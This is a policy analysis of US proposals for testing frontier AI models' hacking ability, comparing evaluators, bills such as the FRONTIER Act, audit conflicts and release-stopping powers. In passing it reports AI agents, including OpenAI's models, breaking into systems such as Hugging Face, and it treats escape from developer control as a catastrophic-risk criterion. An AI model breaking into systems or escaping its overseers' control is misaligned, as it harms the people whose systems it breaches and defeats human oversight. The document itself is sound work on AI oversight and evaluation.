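No single body has the skill, access, independence and authority to test a frontier model's hacking ability and act on the result, so most American proposals divide the work. They disagree mainly about whether private auditors or government staff should examine the models, and whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

### Seven candidates

The table rates seven possible evaluators as they stood in December 2026, before any of the proposed changes. "Models" means access to unreleased models, and "Secrets" means access to classified knowledge of attackers and their tools. The three "Free of" columns cover independence. The ratings are rough judgements, and a reader could reasonably put several of them one step higher or lower.

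| Evaluator | Skill | Models | Secrets | Free of developers | Free of spying | Free of politicians | Openness | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High | High | Low | None | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Private auditors | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | High | High | Medium | None |
| Civilian agency (CAISI) | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | None |
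| Intelligence agency (NSA) | High | Medium | High | Medium | None | Low | Low | Medium |
| Energy Department | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium | Low | Low | None |
| Federally funded research centres | Medium | Low | High | High | Low | Medium | Low | None |
| International body | Medium | Low | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | None |

CAISI gets a low rating for independence from elected officials because the administration ordered it to stop publishing. UK AISI would rate higher on openness but, like CAISI, cannot stop a release. The bodies that know most about real attackers are among the least open. Developers rate high on power over releases because they normally decide whether to release their own models, but they also gain most from a favorable evaluation.

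### Developers

A developer can test a model throughout its training, long before any outsider sees it. The main bill before the House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would leave much of the testing to developers. Each large developer would set its own danger thresholds in a framework it writes and publishes, test its models against them and decide whether to release each one. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. A developer that broke its framework or knowingly misreported its results could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

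The objection to companies testing their own models is that they have a commercial interest in the results. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf pointed out that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, the company was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That does not show that Anthropic's tests are wrong, but investors would notice an unfavorable result, so someone without a stake in the company should check the favorable ones.

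Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reported that Anthropic had begun working with some. They could examine models that the company uses internally but has not released, which a test just before launch would miss. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it.

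### Private auditors and who pays them

The FRONTIER Act would add two kinds of private check, depending on a developer's size over the previous three years.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings.

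A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not ask it to soften a report before the government saw it.

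The company would still choose and pay its assessor. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) identified the same conflict of interest in a similar plan from OpenAI and suggested the usual remedies of rotating auditors and having someone other than the company select them. The problem would be worse than in ordinary accounting because there are only about five frontier developers. If one of them stopped using an assessor, the others would know why, and the assessor could lose about a fifth of its possible customers.

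The government would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This would give assessors a reason to report every possible problem, countering their incentive to report few in order to win their next contract. Which incentive is stronger would depend on how often the government revoked licences.

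Lawsuits would add little pressure on assessors to be careful. The bill makes licensed assessors immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. This immunity could help persuade firms to enter a new and risky business, but it would leave most victims unable to sue a careless assessor.

The bill does not require assessors to run their own hacking tests. Each would propose its methods when applying for a licence, and could rely on the developer's results unless the Commerce Department's rules required otherwise. Assessors would be entitled to the developer's unredacted records but not to classified intelligence, so they could not compare a model with secret hacking tools.

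The public would see a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The bill exempts assessment materials held by the Commerce Department from freedom of information requests, so outsiders could not use one to challenge a redaction. The federal and state attorneys general could ask for a review of a redaction.

### Two roles for CAISI

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a wider draft, the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would make CAISI a permanent body with a legal mandate, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. CAISI would evaluate AI systems itself and license the private assessors. The draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, almost seven times CAISI's funding in 2026, and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

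The FRONTIER Act would give licensing and rule-making to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and it does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need. The bill creates the office in one line of its definitions and authorises no budget for it. Fees would cover only the cost of registering developers.

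If the bill passed, CAISI could still test models under its existing agreements. But the draft would have given the office that licenses assessors its own testers, who could judge whether an assessor's methods were sound. The new Under Secretary would have to hire such testers or borrow them from CAISI.

### A compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law gives CAISI the largest testing role of any of these plans. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm.

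This would prevent one official from becoming a censor of new technology, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. It would work reasonably well for moderate risks, since customers could avoid a product with a bad report. Khan considers it weakest for catastrophes, which a published warning does not prevent and a later lawsuit does not undo.

The blueprint also lets a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline. A short calculation shows how often that could happen. Suppose that two models arrive in an average month, at random, and CAISI can start two tests a month. The chance that n models arrive in a given month is:

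chance of n models = e^(−2) × 2^n / n!

CAISI could test two models a month, which would be enough on average, but three or more would arrive in about a third of months. If every model that CAISI could not start testing in the month it arrived missed its deadline, about 27% of models would go out untested. Doubling capacity to four tests a month would cut that to about 4%. CAISI would therefore need staff who were idle in quiet months, which a legislature may be reluctant to fund. Developers could also make the problem worse by submitting models at the same time.

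Khan's alternatives are to match funding to the number of evaluations or to give CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. An extension would fix the incentive, but a developer could lose weeks through no fault of its own.

Khan also questions building a private auditing industry for about five companies. The plan resembles FedRAMP, in which accredited private firms check cloud services for federal agencies. That model suits a large number of products. With so few frontier developers, government staff could test the models themselves, start sooner and avoid taking the companies' money. The argument is persuasive for pre-deployment evaluation but less so for continuous checks on how a company uses its models internally, where the work could grow quickly.

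Government testers would also be subject to industry influence. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with AI developers and to hire people temporarily, many of them from those same companies. Khan recommends recusal rules, waiting periods and published methods, and would give the public body the final say over what the methods contain.

### The Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme, in which developers of the most advanced models would have to take part. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. Developers that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

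The bill would require testing but would not set a passing score, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

The Department of Energy is a plausible choice because its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest computers and employ many people with security clearances. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has also worked on AI safeguards, helping Anthropic build a classifier. The department does not break into foreign networks on the NSA's scale, so it has less to gain from keeping a software flaw secret. But hacking is not its main speciality, and it would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as CAISI. Its secretary also answers to the president, so moving the tests there would not protect them from political pressure.

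The draft Great American AI Act would use the laboratories without compelling anyone. The department and NIST would set up shared test facilities for government and private bodies, develop evaluations that others could repeat, and prioritize finding security vulnerabilities. The laboratories would normally charge for their resources. CAISI could then use their secure computers instead of building its own. Khan names classified computing as one of the main costs of a credible evaluator.

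### Research centres as a check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists would leave the NSA's director in charge of the threshold for covered frontier models but have federally funded research centres assess the standards. These centres are non-profits that work for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

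The centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, so they could see the classified threshold without the delay of setting up a new body. Their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. They would advise, and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision, much as agencies do under FedRAMP.

The centres would be judging the NSA's work, so they need to be independent of the NSA as well as of developers. All four work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre is a poor choice for checking the agency. Carnegie Mellon's institute would be more convincing, especially if Congress or the Commerce Department paid for the review and received the report directly.

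The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and base the criteria on what an organisation does. Officials could adopt this part quickly, since it would reveal no test questions and would let a rejected hospital or bank see which requirement it had failed.

### An international body

An international evaluator could reassure governments that distrust American or British results, but it would struggle to get the models. In September the White House did not want even Britain testing new American models first, so it would be unlikely to let a group of countries hold unreleased ones without safeguards.

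Under a more modest plan in the draft Great American AI Act, the Energy Department and NIST would form coalitions with like-minded governments to promote technical standards and share good security practice. China could join only if the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with World Trade Organization rules. Like the existing network of AI institutes, these coalitions could make their members' results easier to compare, but they would not give China a reason to believe American results or Americans a way to check Chinese ones.

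Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline needs much less trust than a shared laboratory, because neither side has to hand over a model.

### Who could stop a model?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. He proposed compulsory outside testing for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a model with unacceptable risks, subject to protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

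In November Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. He would let the government block risky training as well as release. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

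Under the November plan, evaluators would need access to a model much earlier than the last month before launch, while its abilities are still changing, because a test that late cannot inform a decision about training. They would also have to judge how much a model might help build its successor, and Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure this. Hacking tests are far more mature, and Congress could make them compulsory without waiting for the rest.

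The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a narrower power to stop models. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which a high benchmark score alone would not establish. For hacking, the term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model would have to carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, give help with a cyberweapon that is not publicly available, or escape its developer's or user's control.

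### Where the proposals stand

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July and had seen no further action by early September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee vote that month and wanted new language on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September.

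In November Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and disclosure of automated AI research, and set up channels for working with government and outside researchers, according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026).

| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a model because of its risks | Status in December 2026 |
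|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with private assessors checking | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Introduced July 2026, not passed |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, with private assessors checking developers | The developer | Discussion draft |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The developer, once it has complied | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Outside researchers and government, in part | Not settled | Outline |
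| Federation of American Scientists' plan | NSA, with research centres checking | The developer | Policy proposal |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The developer | Company proposal |
| Amodei's plans | An agency or authorised private testers | The government | Company proposals |

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. House Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies in the next Congress, so the FRONTIER Act could return in a stricter form.

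### The case against a government gate

Opponents fear that any official test will become a licence in practice. Developers don't want to offend the people who will examine their next model, so they may treat a recommendation as an order and ask for permission that no law requires. Events in 2026 support this fear. The June executive order ruled out licensing, but within weeks the Commerce Secretary wrote of having approved Fable 5.

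The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the objection. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would need written reasons, and a company could go to court over a restriction imposed in any other way. But officials could still use export controls again by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

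A sceptic could also point to the bill's registration rule, which would bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, except that the bill gives Commerce no grounds for refusing a properly completed filing. The department could also by regulation raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it, so officials could not gradually extend the law to smaller models. But more efficient training could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it within the law.

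Republican Representative Eric Burlison objected at a hearing on 2 December that rules taking two or three years to develop would arrive after the technology had changed. The FRONTIER Act's timetable partly supports his objection, because the first report could take about two years even if officials met every deadline. The licensing rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law. Once the first suitable assessor was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one, and the first report could take another six months.

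The delay matters more because the bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office says this provision is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53. Khan warned of the same problem in OpenAI's blueprint: if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, there may be a period when neither is in operation. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

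Burlison and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute would rather enforce existing laws against hacking, fraud and deceptive trade practices. Chilson argued that the recent break-ins by AI agents "trace back to human decisions" about how to set up the tests, and that the law can require companies to make those decisions with reasonable care. His argument holds for the break-ins, where the company itself ran the model. It is weaker for a released model that strangers misuse, because the company may have taken reasonable care and the attackers may be beyond the reach of the law. The main federal hacking law also requires intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told an agent to break in.

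Some critics suspect that large companies want regulation to keep out competitors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI chief, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Similarly, Khan says the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint could become a barrier to start-ups trying to develop frontier models. The FRONTIER Act addresses this concern better than the blueprint does, because it would require a licensed assessor only for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

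Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the Great American AI Act was inadequate for the dangers of advanced AI. At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require tests of AI models for dangerous hacking ability before release.

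### One body tests, another checks, a third decides

Having different parties run the tests, check the results and make the decisions can keep one conflict of interest from controlling the whole process. A tester that wants access to the next model may be lenient, but a checker that doesn't need access has no reason to excuse that leniency. An official who didn't run the test has no result of their own to defend when making a decision.

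The division works only if the bodies would make different mistakes. If a tester misses 20% of dangerous models and an independent checker also misses 20%, both will miss about 4%:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If the checker only reads the tester's report, or uses the same faulty cyber range, the chance that both miss a dangerous model could stay close to 20%. If the two bodies' errors are independent, requiring both to agree before anyone acts would cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, but the system would then miss 36% of dangerous models, because a mistake by either body would be enough to let one through. A better rule would be to order a further test whenever the two disagree.

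The bodies also need to answer to different people. If CAISI tested a model, the proposed Under Secretary checked the result and the Commerce Secretary made the decision, the Commerce Secretary would still be in charge of all three steps.

### A disputed result under two designs

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model took over a well-defended simulated network in eight of ten runs. The developer replies that a misconfigured router gave the model a head start, as one did in UK AISI's Zero Energy range. The model failed all ten runs on the developer's repaired copy of the network. The evaluator's test may overstate the danger, but ten failed runs are too few to rule it out, and the developer that ran them wants to sell the model.

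Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor would find the problem and the Commerce Department would decide what to do. If the assessor concluded on 1 March that the risk was catastrophic and imminent, and the Secretary acted the day after the referral, the latest dates would be as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March | The assessor refers the case to the Commerce Secretary |
| 5 March | The Secretary suspends the model with a provisional order |
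| 15 March | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 14 April | The Secretary decides the outcome of the hearing |
| 19 April | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| Mid-July | A final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to prove the case and show the developer all the information behind the order. The developer could therefore examine the router's settings, which it might never see under the NSA's classified process. The bill also allows, but does not require, the Under Secretary to order a new assessment to reproduce the result. If another assessor ran the model 59 times on a repaired range and the model failed every time, the upper limit on its success rate would fall to about 5%.

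The weak point is that the Secretary would choose the hearing officer who reviews the Secretary's own order. Except on constitutional claims, no court could intervene until the order became final. That could take 45 days, compared with the 18 days Anthropic's models were off the market in June. A judge could then overturn the order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Finding the developer's test more convincing would not be enough. But the final order would be public, with redactions, and Congress would receive a copy within three days.

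Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, the NSA would run or oversee the test and a research centre would review it. The centre's engineers could inspect the range, find the router fault and check whether the model still passed the classified threshold on a repaired copy. They could also ask whether a range with that fault should count towards the threshold at all. The FRONTIER Act's private assessors could not raise that question because they would not know the threshold. The centre would report to the cleared agencies, but the NSA could reject its advice.

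The answer would matter less. If the NSA's view prevailed, the government could ask for early access to the model, and the developer could refuse. If the NSA was wrong, the developer would have no hearing, no published reasons and no obvious way to have a court review the result. The public might never learn that the two bodies had disagreed.

The research centre is more likely than the FRONTIER Act's procedure to catch a technical mistake, but less likely to expose a political one. Congress could combine them by requiring a cleared research centre to repeat any disputed test before a provisional order could become final. Forty-five days is enough for 59 runs if the centre already has a copy of the range and the developer supplies the model. The centre should not be one that the NSA sponsors. It should send its findings to the court and Congress as well as the Secretary, so that an official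 who overruled the findings would have to explain why.
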